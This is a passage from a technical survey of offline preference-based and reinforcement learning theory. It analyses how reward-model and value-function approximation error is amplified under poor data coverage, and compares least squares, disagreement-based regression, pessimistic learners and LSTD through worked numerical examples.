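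Now suppose the record contains one- and two-paragraph summaries in equal numbers and none with three. F again contains all straight lines, and the true rewards for one, two and three paragraphs are 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The comparator always writes three paragraphs, and the baseline is the data policy. The line with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 matches r* on every recorded pair, so the denominator is zero. Its score for the comparator is too low by 0.7, which is the numerator, so K is infinite. If three paragraphs were worth 0.3 instead, nothing in the record would distinguish this case from the first, but r* would be a straight line and K would be about 2.1.

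A small K can be more misleading than an infinite one, which at least makes it clear that the theorem gives no guarantee. Suppose the record is the same, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, as in the original summary example, and the comparator writes two paragraphs. All lines have some error slope between one and two paragraphs, and K is about 0.7, which is excellent coverage. Zhan and colleagues' bound would then shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

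Their learner keeps every candidate in F that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose lowest value across these candidates is highest. With enough data, only lines with a slope close to 1 remain. All of them rank three paragraphs first, so the learner writes three paragraphs and has a regret of 1. If F also contained r*, K would still be 0.7, but r* would be among the remaining candidates. The lowest value of three paragraphs would then be below that of two, and the learner would choose correctly.

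Rashidinejad and Tian's proof for a related method shows where this goes wrong. To stop the learned policy from being overrated, they replace the least favourable reward in F with r*, which is valid only because r* is in F. K measures how badly a candidate could underrate the comparator, but it doesn't limit how far every candidate could overrate some other policy.

### Linear rewards with a small error everywhere

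Feature coverage does give a valid bound on approximation error if the error is small everywhere, and not just on the record. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove such a bound for least squares. Suppose some weights θ satisfy

r*(x,a) = θᵀφ(x,a) + ρ(x,a), with |ρ(x,a)| ≤ ε∞ for every prompt and response.

With unlimited data, least squares gives the weights θ̂ = Σ⁻¹E_ref[φ·r*]. Substituting for r* gives

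θ̂ − θ = Σ⁻¹E_ref[φ·ρ].

For a response with features u, the fitted score therefore differs from θᵀu by E_ref[ρ · uᵀΣ⁻¹φ]. Since |ρ| is at most ε∞, this is at most ε∞ times the average of |uᵀΣ⁻¹φ|. An average absolute value is at most the root mean square, and the mean square here is uᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹u = uᵀΣ⁻¹u. The true reward may differ from θᵀu by another ε∞, so

|f̂ − r*| ≤ ε∞(1 + √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)).

The square root multiplies the error in the weights. The 1 accounts for the residual at the response itself, which feature coverage cannot reduce. This term is also why ε₂ cannot replace ε∞ here, since the residual at an unrecorded response could be any size without affecting ε₂. For three-paragraph summaries, the best line has ε∞ = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × (1 + √9.9) = 2.07, just above the actual error of 1.98.

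A small residual can cause a large error when it is correlated with a feature. Let e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and θ = (0.5, 0.4). Suppose the recorded responses have features e₁ + 0.1·s·e₂, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their residual is ε∞·s, with ε∞ = 0.02. A third response, with features e₂ and residual −0.02, is never recorded.

| Response | Features | Linear part θᵀφ | True reward | Fitted score |
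|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, s = +1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Recorded, s = −1 | (1, −0.1) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Never recorded | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The second feature changes by only 0.1 in either direction, and each change comes with an extra 0.02 of reward. Least squares attributes this extra reward to the feature, so its second weight is too high by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, or 10ε∞. It fits the record perfectly, and ε₂ is zero. The error on the third response is 0.22, which equals the bound because Σ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01 and uᵀΣ⁻¹u is 100. The greedy policy picks this response and has a regret of 0.18.

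Given the two recorded rewards and a residual of at most 0.02, the second weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, so the third response's reward could be anything from 0.38 to 0.82. The least-squares score of 0.60 is the midpoint of that range, so no other way of fitting the reward would have a smaller worst-case error here.

Suppose instead that 99% of the recorded responses have features e₁ and a true reward of 0.5, and the other 1% are all the same response, with features e₂. Σ is almost the same as before, with diagonal entries 0.99 and 0.01, and uᵀΣ⁻¹u is still 100 for e₂. But the second weight is now the average reward of the responses with features e₂. This is 0.38, which differs from 0.4 by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the response's score is exactly right. If many responses had features e₂, with different residuals, the weight would still be within ε∞ of 0.4.

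Feature coverage is the same for these two records because it depends on the data only through Σ. But the density ratio for the response with features e₂ is infinite in the first record and 100 in the second. A pessimistic learner that penalises density ratios would therefore never choose this response if trained on the first record.

A learner that penalises poor feature coverage might choose the third response, because a penalty that allows only for estimation error again shrinks too far as the number of records grows. With a penalty of √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u/n), the learner picks the best recorded response if it has 10,000 records, but the third response if it has a million. Using the full bound, ε∞(1 + √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)), as the penalty solves this problem because the bound is valid for every response. With unlimited data, the three-step argument for pessimism then limits regret to twice the comparator's penalty.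 This is a single-policy guarantee with feature coverage, but the learner needs to know ε∞, and any value for it is hard to justify for responses nobody has rated.

The guarantee can also be weak with many features. Averaged over the record, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ always equals the number of features d (provided Σ is invertible), so at least one recorded response has a coefficient of d or more. Lattimore and colleagues use a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which says that a suitably designed record can bring the coefficient down to d or less for every response. The experiment by Lee and colleagues used 3,072 features, so even such a record would give a bound of ε∞(1 + √3,072), or about 56ε∞. If ε∞ were 0.02, the bound would be 1.13, which is wider than the full range of rewards between 0 and 1.

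This limit applies to the error at the worst response. Lattimore and colleagues contrast it with ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the data. The mean squared error is then of order d/n + ε∞², with no factor of d multiplying the approximation error.

Better algorithms cannot remove the factor √d in general. Lattimore and colleagues prove this even for the much easier task where the learner can query any action and see its true reward without noise. In their construction, each action's feature vector is one of a set of almost perpendicular unit vectors, and the number of such vectors that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. One action has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. If θ is the feature vector of the good action, θᵀφ is 1 for that action and close to 0 for the rest, so the reward is nearly linear in the features. But the learner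 can find the good action only by trying actions one after another, which takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average with k actions.

For 3,072 features, the lower bound from Lattimore and colleagues implies that in some problems a learner needs over two million queries to get within 5ε∞ of the best action. If it accepts an error of about 160ε∞, roughly 26,000 well-chosen queries are always enough, but an offline learner cannot choose its queries. This lower bound is for worst-case features, and Lattimore and colleagues note that not every set of features is this hard.

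Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth of the approximation error "misspecification amplification". They measure coverage in two ways. The first is a class-restricted coefficient that compares each function with an approximation inside F. They prefer it because it equals feature coverage for linear functions even when the target is not linear. The lower bounds for linear features extend to this coefficient, so an error of order √C·ε∞ is unavoidable in the worst case. The second is the largest density ratio, which is never smaller than the class-restricted coefficient. They prove that if this ratio is finite, a modified form of regression can keep the approximation error at order ε∞, however large the ratio is.

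## Average error, worst-case error and the choice of estimator

The way the learner fits the reward also affects how much approximation error grows away from the data, as Amortila and colleagues show for least squares. They measure coverage by C∞, the largest density ratio for the policy being tested. They assume that F contains a function f̄ within ε∞ of the true reward r* at every prompt and response, so the mean squared error of f̄ is at most ε∞² under any policy.

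Although f̄ is safe to use anywhere, least squares may choose a different function. The squared error of the least-squares fit under the tested policy has an upper bound of order C∞ε∞² + C∞·log|F|/n. The first term cannot be improved in general, because this error can come arbitrarily close to it even with unlimited data.

### How least squares picks the worse function

In a discrete version of their construction, a prompt has 100 equally common responses, all with a true reward of 0.5. Each rating is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that always gives the same response has C∞ = 100. The class contains two functions, and ε∞ is 0.05.

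| | Share of the record | True reward | Score under f̄ | Score under f_bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| The other 99 responses | 99% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

f̄ is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 on the record and under every policy. f_bad is exactly right about 99 responses and wrong by 0.49 about the first. Its mean squared error on the record is 0.01 × 0.49² = 0.0024, slightly less than that of f̄, so with enough data least squares picks f_bad. Under a policy that always gives response 1, the squared error is then 0.24 instead of 0.0025. The same happens for any error below 0.5 on response 1, so the squared error can come as close as one likes to C∞ε∞² = 0.25.

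f_bad is the better of the two under a policy that never gives response 1. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for imperfect models, splits the squared test error of a fit f into E[(f̄ − r*)²], E[(f − f̄)²] and a cross term 2E[(f̄ − r*)(f − f̄)]. For f_bad on response 1, these are 0.0025, 0.1936 and 0.044. On the other responses they are 0.0025, 0.0025 and −0.005, which add up to zero. The cross term can therefore reduce or increase the error, but a greedy policy picks the response that f_bad overrates, where the cross term increases it.

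All responses are equally good here, so no policy has any regret. If the true reward of response 1 is instead 0.1 and both functions keep the same errors, f_bad gives response 1 a score of 0.59 and every other response 0.5. The greedy policy then picks response 1 and has a regret of 0.4. With f̄, response 1 scores 0.15 and the others score 0.55, so the greedy policy has no regret.

Comparisons would help in this example because f̄ is off by a constant, which cancels between two responses to the same prompt. But if f̄ were instead 0.05 too high on half of the responses and 0.05 too low on the rest, least squares on reward differences would also select f_bad, because its centred mean squared error is 0.0024, compared with 0.0025 for f̄.

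The two functions fit almost equally well, so least squares needs a lot of data to pick the worse one, f_bad, consistently. With the 2,000 ratings in the original example, it picks f_bad roughly half the time. With two million, it does so about 98% of the time.

Some obvious alternatives to least squares also have problems. Averaging the two functions is a standard way to improve on least squares in a small class, but when f_bad's error on response 1 is 0.5, the best average on the record weights them equally. Its squared error on response 1 is still 0.076, about 30 times that of f̄. Another alternative is to minimise the largest difference between a score and a rating, since the assumption is about the largest error, but Amortila and colleagues show that this fails when ratings are noisy. If ratings are 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct score is 0.25. Once a rating of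 1 appears, this score has a largest difference of 0.75, so the method gives a score of 0.5 instead.

Weighting each record by its density ratio under the tested policy would make least squares return f̄. However, an offline learner derives its policy from the fitted reward, so the right weights are not yet available when it fits the reward.

### The Lebesgue constant for linear rewards

For a linear reward class, the amplification has an exact form. With unlimited data, least squares maps any true reward g to a fitted function Pg, and it leaves a weighted sum of the features unchanged. If r* = θᵀφ + ρ, where |ρ| is at most ε∞, the fit is therefore θᵀφ + Pρ. The Lebesgue constant is the most by which this map can increase a function's largest absolute value:

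Λ = the maximum over g of ‖Pg‖∞ / ‖g‖∞,

where ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute value of g. The error of the fit is at most (1 + Λ)ε∞. Mathematicians have studied such constants since 1910 to find out when polynomial approximations converge, according to *Regularized Weighted Discrete Least Squares Approximation Using Gauss Quadrature Points* (2018).

In linear regression on randomly drawn data, the Lebesgue constant is the exact quantity that governs how much least squares amplifies a uniform approximation error, and any method that minimises squared error on the data depends on it. Maran and Szepesvári summarise this finding from their earlier paper, *Beyond Least Squares* (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026).

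For a response with features u, the amplification factor is the average of |uᵀΣ⁻¹φ| over the record, where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the recorded features. Λ is the largest amplification factor over all responses. The earlier bound for linear rewards used √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), the square root of feature coverage, instead of this average. That square root is always at least as large as the average. A residual can produce the full amplification at u if it equals +ε∞ wherever uᵀΣ⁻¹φ is positive and −ε∞ wherever it is negative.

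This explains why the response had very different errors in the two earlier sets of records, even though its feature coverage was 100 in both. In the first set, uᵀΣ⁻¹φ is +10 or −10 for every recorded response, so the factor is 10. In the second, it is 100 for the 1% of records with the response's own features and 0 for the rest, so the factor is 1. A developer can compute these factors from the features, without any ratings.

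With d features, the factor can be far below the √d that a well-designed record guarantees. For example, suppose the responses cover an interval evenly and the 3,073 features are a constant and the first 1,536 pairs of sine and cosine waves. The factor is then the Lebesgue constant, which is about 4.2, while √d is about 55. The factor can also be much larger than √d on a record that the learner did not design. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) warns that it can grow with √n when the learner cannot choose the features it observes.

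Maran and Szepesvári extend the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of infinitely many features and penalises large weights. The effective dimension is the number of features that the penalty leaves largely free. If every feature is bounded by 1, Λ is at most the square root of the effective dimension. For wave-like features in one dimension whose importance falls steadily with frequency, Λ grows only logarithmically as the penalty weakens. But they construct other kernels for which Λ grows in proportion to the square root of the effective dimension, so a low effective dimension does not ensure mild amplification.

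Adding features to a reward model can therefore make it worse even with unlimited data. The added features improve this bound only if they reduce ε∞ by a larger factor than they increase 1 + Λ. Nothing suggests that the last layer of a language model has the regular structure of sine waves, so the favourable results for sine waves cannot be assumed to apply to it.

### Disagreement-based regression

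f_bad fitted better than f̄ because small improvements on 99 responses outweighed a large error on one. Amortila and colleagues propose an estimator, disagreement-based regression, that ignores such small improvements. When it compares two functions f and g, it uses only the records on which they differ by at least a threshold τ. The filter W_{f,g}(x,a) is 1 if |f(x,a) − g(x,a)| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise. With yᵢ for the i-th rating, the learner chooses the f in F that minimises

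max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ W_{f,g}(xᵢ,aᵢ) · [(f(xᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

The objective compares each candidate f with every rival g on the records filtered for that pair. Its value for f is the largest amount by which any rival fits those records better. This value is never negative, because f can be its own rival. The objective subtracts the rival's loss because some pairs' records have noisier ratings than others.

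In the example, if τ = 3ε∞ = 0.15, the filter removes the 99 accurate responses because f_bad and f̄ differ by only 0.05 on them. It keeps response 1, where they differ by 0.44 and f̄ has the smaller squared error. With unlimited data, the objective is 0.01 × (0.2401 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.0024 for f_bad and 0 for f̄, so the learner chooses f̄.

This takes much less data than least squares needs to settle on f_bad. About 20 of 2,000 records are ratings of response 1. The learner chooses f̄ if their average is below 0.77, the midpoint between the two scores. With exactly 20 such ratings, it makes the wrong choice only if at least 16 are 1, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

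The method works for larger classes because, with unlimited data, no rival can beat f̄ on the filtered records. Take any f in F and a response where |f − f̄| ≥ τ, with τ at least 2ε∞. Since f̄ is within ε∞ of r*, the error of f must be at least τ − ε∞, which is at least ε∞. On average over the noise in the rating, the two squared losses therefore differ by

(f − r*)² − (f̄ − r*)² ≥ (τ − ε∞)² − ε∞² = τ² − 2τε∞ ≥ 0.

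Least squares has no such property, because f can make up for its large errors with small gains elsewhere.

f̄ therefore has an objective value of zero with unlimited data, and close to zero with a large sample. The chosen function f̂ does at least as well, even with f̄ as its rival. It follows that f̂ can differ from f̄ by τ or more only on responses that are very rare in the data. With τ = 3ε∞, its error on all other responses is at most 4ε∞, which contributes at most 16ε∞² to the squared error. The rare responses contribute at most another ε∞² plus an estimation term multiplied by C∞. With high probability, the squared error under the tested policy is therefore at most

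17ε∞² + O(C∞ · log|F| / n).

For ε∞ = 0.05, the first part is 0.0425 for any C∞. With unlimited data, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.21, compared with up to 0.5 for least squares when C∞ is 100. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor of 17 to 10 by setting τ to 2ε∞, but the estimation term then shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n. They do not know the best possible factor.

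The coverage coefficient remains in the estimation term because a finite sample contains few ratings of rare responses.

The threshold τ is difficult to choose in practice. In the example, any τ above 0.05 and up to 0.44 works. At 0.05 or below, the filter keeps every record and the method chooses f_bad, as least squares does. Above 0.44, the filter keeps no records and the two functions tie. In general, a threshold that is too high is safe but weakens the guarantee, because the method stops distinguishing functions that differ by less than τ.

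Amortila and colleagues also give a version that does not require ε∞ as an input. It tries thresholds that double from a small value up to 1 and records which functions nearly minimise the objective at each. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some function is a near-minimiser there and at every larger threshold, and returns such a function. Since f̄ is a near-minimiser at every threshold of 3ε∞ or more, the chosen threshold is no larger than the first one on the list in this range. The returned function is therefore also a near-minimiser at that first threshold. The constant is somewhat larger than when ε∞ is known, because the first threshold in the range can be almost 6ε∞.

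The greater obstacle is computation. The filter switches abruptly between 0 and 1 as f changes, so standard optimisation methods do not apply, and Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. A learner could compare all pairs among a few hundred candidates, but half a billion candidates, a moderate number in an earlier example, would give about 10¹⁷ pairs. The proofs also cover only finite classes and squared loss on numerical ratings. Extending them to other losses, such as the one for Bradley–Terry comparisons, is an open problem.

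### Adding a penalty for poor coverage

Amortila and colleagues use their estimator without a penalty. The following bound for a pessimistic learner is not in their paper, but a short derivation from their analysis gives it. Fix τ = 3ε∞ and a failure probability δ. For any policy π, E_π[|f̂ − r*|] has three parts:

1. f̄ differs from r* by at most ε∞.
2. Where the filter removes a response, f̂ differs from f̄ by less than 3ε∞.
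3. Where the filter keeps a response, the change of measure used before bounds the average difference between f̂ and f̄ by √C(π) times their root-mean-square difference on the filtered record. Here C(π) is the average ratio.

On the filtered record, f̂'s error is at least twice that of f̄, so (f̂ − f̄)² is at most three times (f̂ − r*)² − (f̄ − r*)². The analysis of the min–max objective already bounds the average of that last quantity. Putting the parts together gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all policies at once,

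|E_π[f̂] − V(π)| ≤ 4ε∞ + s√C(π), where s = √(160 · log(|F|/δ) / n)

and V(π) is the true value of π. Now let the learner choose the policy π̂ that maximises E_π[f̂] − s√C(π). The same three steps as in the earlier pessimism proof show that, for every comparator π,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 8ε∞ + 2s√C(π).

No coverage coefficient multiplies the approximation error, and only the comparator's coverage multiplies the estimation error. The penalty does not contain ε∞, because the bound on the approximation error is the same for every policy and so does not affect which policy the learner chooses. A penalty that allows only for estimation error is therefore enough here, whereas after least squares it eventually became too small. With the adaptive threshold, the learner does not need to know ε∞, and the first term becomes at most 14ε∞ plus a term that vanishes as n grows. The learner still needs to know π_ref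 to compute C(π).

A greedy policy based on the same estimator also avoids amplifying the approximation error, but its estimation term is s√C(π) + s√C(π̂). With a million records and log(|F|/δ) = 23, s is about 0.06. If the comparator's coefficient is 2 and the learned policy's could be as high as 10,000, the estimation term is about 0.17 for the pessimistic learner and up to 6 for the greedy one. Making even the pessimistic bound small takes far more data when the comparator is poorly covered, since its estimation term is 1.2 when C(π) = 100. The constant of 160 probably overstates how much data is needed in ordinary problems.

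The constant of 8 is a more serious weakness. The table compares this bound with the earlier bound for least squares followed by pessimism with a known radius, assuming unlimited data and ε₂ = ε∞ = 0.05.

| Comparator's coverage coefficient | Least squares, 2ε₂√(C − 1) | Disagreement-based regression, 8ε∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

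Least squares has the better guarantee for a well-covered comparator, provided the learner knows the radius. Disagreement-based regression gives a better bound only when the coverage coefficient exceeds 17, and this threshold is higher if ε₂ is smaller than ε∞.

The factor of 8 is nearly tight. Suppose a prompt has two equally common responses with true rewards of 0.69 and 0.30. f̄ scores them at 0.64 and 0.35, and a function h scores them at 0.491 and 0.499. The two functions differ by 0.149 on each response, just below the threshold of 0.15, so the filter removes every record and the functions tie. If the learner chooses h, the greedy policy picks the second response and has a regret of 0.39, almost exactly 8ε∞. The penalty makes no difference because both responses have the same coverage.

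Least squares would choose f̄ in this case, with a mean squared error of 0.0025 against 0.04. A sensible refinement would be to find all functions that nearly minimise the min–max objective and then pick the one with the smallest squared error. Each of these functions satisfies a bound of the same form, so the tie-break keeps the guarantee, with slightly larger constants in the estimation term. This refinement would pick f̄ in both examples.

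### When only the average error is small

These results depend on ε∞, which a single badly misjudged response can make large. With straight-line scores for summaries whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the smallest possible ε∞ is 0.5, from a flat line that gives every summary 0.5. The bound 8ε∞ is then 4, even though the true rewards only range from 0 to 1. When three-paragraph summaries were one in a thousand, the least-squares line scored them at 1.98. The filter in disagreement-based regression cannot rule out this line, because it differs from the flat line by 1.48, just under the threshold of 1.5.

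ε∞ is also harder to check than ε₂. Held-out ratings give an upper limit on ε₂ but not on ε∞, since the largest error may be on a response too rare to appear in the sample.

A better estimator cannot avoid the multiplier when only ε₂ is small. The two-function example shows this for learners that must output a function from F. If the class contained only f_bad, ε₂ would be 0.049, and any such learner would be wrong by 0.49 about response 1. The lower bound from Lee and colleagues extends the result to learners that may output any policy, including one not derived from any function in F.

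The approximation part of their construction uses prompts with two responses, one common and one rare, where the rare one has probability 1/C in the data. These prompts make up half of the prompt distribution. Every function in F gives both responses a score of 0.5. The common response's true reward is also 0.5, but the rare response's true reward is higher or lower by √(2C)·ε₂, and the direction varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. F contains no information about the direction, so the learner has to infer it from the ratings at each prompt.

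The construction spreads the ratings over so many prompts that a learner cannot reliably tell which response is better for each one. With C = 100, ε₂ = 0.01 and a million records, there are 4,300 such prompts, each with an average of 1.2 ratings of the rare response. Each rating is 1 with a probability of either 64% or 36%, so one or two ratings are weak evidence. Always giving the common response leads to an average regret of 0.035 over the possible directions. The proof shows that any learner has, for some true reward, an expected regret of at least 0.018 from these prompts.

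The positive result for disagreement-based regression does not contradict this, because ε∞ is large in these problems. All of the approximation error falls on rare responses, which together make up 1/(2C) of the record. An error of √(2C)·ε₂ on this share gives a root-mean-square error of exactly ε₂, so

ε∞ = √(2C) · ε₂.

In the numerical case, ε∞ is 0.14 and √C·ε₂ is 0.1, so an unavoidable regret of order √C·ε₂ is also of order ε∞. Disagreement-based regression guarantees regret of this order, but its explicit bound, 8ε∞, would be 1.1 here, which is too large to be useful in practice. By contrast, in the two-function example, ε∞ and ε₂ are almost equal, and the new estimator removes a factor of √C∞ = 10. How much a learner can gain from changing the estimator therefore depends on whether the approximation error is spread evenly or concentrated on rare responses.

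Lee and colleagues point out that the number of difficult prompts grows with the number of records, so their theorem does not rule out success on a fixed problem with ever more data. If the number of difficult prompts stayed at 4,300 while the records grew to a billion, each prompt would have more than a thousand ratings of the rare response, and a learner could ignore F and average those ratings.

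The theorem also concerns the worst case over problems in which the optimal policy's coefficient is at most C, so it does not show that a large uniform coefficient must cause regret when the optimal policy is well covered.

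## Sequential decisions with approximate value functions and trajectory labels

In the problems so far, the learner gives only one response. In a tutoring conversation or a course of treatment, each action also affects which situations come next. Approximation error can then enter at every step, and a policy can drift into situations that rarely appear in the data.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, such as the conversation so far, and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r*(s,a) between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state s′, whose distribution depends only on s and a. The process either stops after a horizon of H steps or continues indefinitely with a discount factor γ_d, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ_d^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ_d), so a discount factor of 0.99 behaves roughly like a horizon of 100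 steps. A policy's value J(π) is its expected total reward, discounted if applicable. Most of the theory assumes that the data consist of individual steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state.

The learner usually fits a value function. The optimal value Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It solves the Bellman equation Q* = TQ*, where the Bellman update T turns any function q into

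(Tq)(s,a) = r*(s,a) + γ_d · E[max over a′ of q(s′,a′)].

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The difference q − Tq is the Bellman error of q, and only Q* has a Bellman error of zero everywhere.

### Two ways a value class can fall short

Let G be the class of value functions the learner can fit, and μ the distribution of the recorded state-action pairs. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two failures of such a class. As root-mean-square errors on the record, they are

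- ε_Q, the smallest Bellman error of any q in G
- ε_T, the largest distance, over all q in G, from Tq to the nearest function in G.

If G contains Q*, ε_Q is zero. ε_T is zero only if G is complete, meaning it contains the Bellman update of each of its functions. Researchers call ε_T, or its square, the inherent Bellman error.

Completeness matters because the records contain no samples of Q*, and the learner has to build its own regression targets. Fitted Q-iteration, the classical method, starts from some q₀, computes r + γ_d · max q₀(s′,a′) for every record, fits a function q₁ to these targets, and repeats. Each regression estimates the Bellman update of the previous fit, and it can go wrong even if G contains Q*, because that update may lie outside G.

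A standard kind of example has two states, A and B, and one action. Both states lead to B and all rewards are zero, so Q* is zero. For each number θ, the class contains a function with value θ at A and 2θ at B, so it includes Q* at θ = 0. The record contains both states equally often. Starting from θ, the target is 2γ_dθ at both states, and the least-squares fit changes θ to 1.2γ_dθ. With γ_d = 0.95, each round multiplies θ by 1.14. The fitted values grow without limit unless θ starts at zero, however much data there is. Although ε_Q is zero, the Bellman update at θ = 1 is 0.60 away from the nearest function in the class.

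If the class had contained only the zero function, it would have been complete, and fitted Q-iteration would have succeeded. Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but can break completeness. Enlarging the class therefore removes approximation error in one-step problems but can create a new error in sequential ones.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability alone is not enough for efficient learning with value functions. Their later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022), reports that Foster and colleagues confirmed the conjecture in 2021 by showing that offline learning can be intractable even when the data covers every policy and the function class contains every policy's value function.

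### How errors add up over time

For a given policy π, let T^π be the update that uses π's next action instead of the best one. The value that q predicts for π at the start then differs from the true value by

E[q(s₀,π)] − J(π) = Σ_t γ_d^t · E[(q − T^π q)(s_t,a_t)],

where the states and actions are those π would visit. The sum telescopes, because each step subtracts the predicted value of the next state and the next step adds it back. Let d^π be the distribution of state-action pairs that π visits, with discounted weights scaled to add up to 1. The right-hand side is the average Bellman error under d^π, divided by 1 − γ_d.

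A reward model fitted to preferences adds error in the same way. If the learner plans with a fitted reward f̂, its predicted value for π is off by the average of f̂ − r* under d^π, again divided by 1 − γ_d. Coverage now matters for both the states π reaches and the actions it takes in them.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, apply the telescoping sum to a comparator π and to the greedy policy π_q, which picks the action with the highest q in every state. They obtain

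J(π) − J(π_q) ≤ (E_{d^π}[Tq − q] + E_{d^{π_q}}[q − Tq]) / (1 − γ_d).

This is the sequential form of the earlier split, so the greedy policy's own coverage appears again and makes a uniform multiplier necessary.

To use the inequality, the learner needs a function with a small Bellman error on the record. The obvious estimate of that error is the mean squared difference between q(s,a) and r + γ_d · max q(s′,a′). But this also includes the random variation in the value of the next state, so it wrongly penalises functions whose values vary a lot. The minimax algorithm that Xie and Jiang analyse corrects for this by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in a second, helper class achieves on the same targets. The correction works if the helper class contains the Bellman updates, and ε_T now measures the distance to that class. With high probability, regret is at most

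2√(2C_eff)/(1 − γ_d) · (ε_Q + ε_T)

plus estimation terms. C_eff is the largest mean square of the ratio d^π/μ on the record, taken over all greedy policies the class can produce. The comparator is the best of these policies, but it can be any other policy if C_eff includes that policy's ratio too. Both approximation errors enter to the first power, and both carry the square root of the uniform coefficient. The estimation terms carry the same square root, and some of them shrink only as n^(−1/4) unless the approximation errors are zero.

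Earlier bounds were looser. Chen and Jiang credit Munos (2003) with the original definition of concentrability, and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) combined such a coefficient with the inherent Bellman error. Those analyses concern iterative methods such as fitted Q-iteration, for which the horizon factor is squared. If every regression is within e of the Bellman update at every state and action, the errors build up to a distance of at most e/(1 − γ_d) from Q*, because T shrinks differences between functions by a factor of γ_d. Acting greedily on a function at that distance gives a regret of at most 2/(1 − γ_d) times the distance, or 2e/(1 − γ_d)². For γ_d = 0.99 this bound is 20,000e, whereas the inequality above gives 200e for a function whose Bellman error is at most e everywhere. Xie and Jiang cite a result by Scherrer and Lesner (2012) that the square is unavoidable for the iterative methods.

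The older coefficients also compare the data with the states a policy visits at a single time step, which can make good coverage look poor. In a long chain of states with a single action, there is only one policy, and if the data follow its distribution d^π exactly, C_eff is 1. But at step t the policy is certain to be in one state, which makes up a share (1 − γ_d)γ_d^t of the data, so the older coefficient is at least 1/(1 − γ_d), or 100 for γ_d = 0.99.

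Even the tighter uniform coefficient can be very large in a sequential problem. Chen and Jiang prove this with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf, and one leaf has a slightly higher chance of a reward than the others. With two actions and 20 steps there are over a million leaves, so any data distribution must give some leaf a share of less than one in a million. No learner can find the best leaf without an exponential number of samples, even if it chooses the data distribution and both approximation errors are zero. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) adds that uniform concentrability can be exponentially large even when the data cover the good policies well. The coefficient can be smaller when a small set of hidden situations generates everything the learner observes, as when a robot sees camera images of a small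 grid. Chen and Jiang show that some data distribution then has a uniform coefficient no larger than the number of hidden situations times the number of actions.

### Amplification in evaluating a single policy

Besides coverage, the learner's use of its own predictions as targets can amplify approximation error, as in the two-state example, even when the task is only to estimate the value of one fixed policy. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) ask how large this amplification must be when the learner fits a weighted sum of features. They define the approximation factor as the error of the learner's value function divided by the error of the best weighted sum, with unlimited data. In ordinary least-squares regression, this factor is 1.

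Their main algorithm is least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which chooses the weights so that the Bellman error is uncorrelated with every feature in the recorded data. In this version of the two-state example, the rewards are 0.28 at A and 0.08 at B. The feature is 1 at A and 2 at B, both states still lead to B, and γ_d is 0.95.

| State | True value | Best multiple of the feature | LSTD |
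|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 | −1.26 |

LSTD predicts negative values although every reward is positive. Its root-mean-square error is 2.65 and the best multiple's is 0.63, so the approximation factor is 4.2. The minimax algorithm would give the same answer if it also used the class as its helper class. LSTD's error is this large even though the record contains both states equally often and no policy's density ratio exceeds 2.

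The factor depends on how nearly singular the LSTD equations are. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári prove that, when errors are root-mean-square errors on the record, it is at most

√(1 + (γ_d · p/σ)²).

Here p is the most that one transition followed by a least-squares fit can enlarge a function, and σ is the smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix after rescaling the features so that their second-moment matrix is the identity. In the example, σ is 0.14 and the bound is 9.2. If γ_d were 0.5, the actual factor would be 1.25. As γ_d approaches 5/6, where fitted Q-iteration starts to diverge, σ approaches zero and the factor grows without bound.

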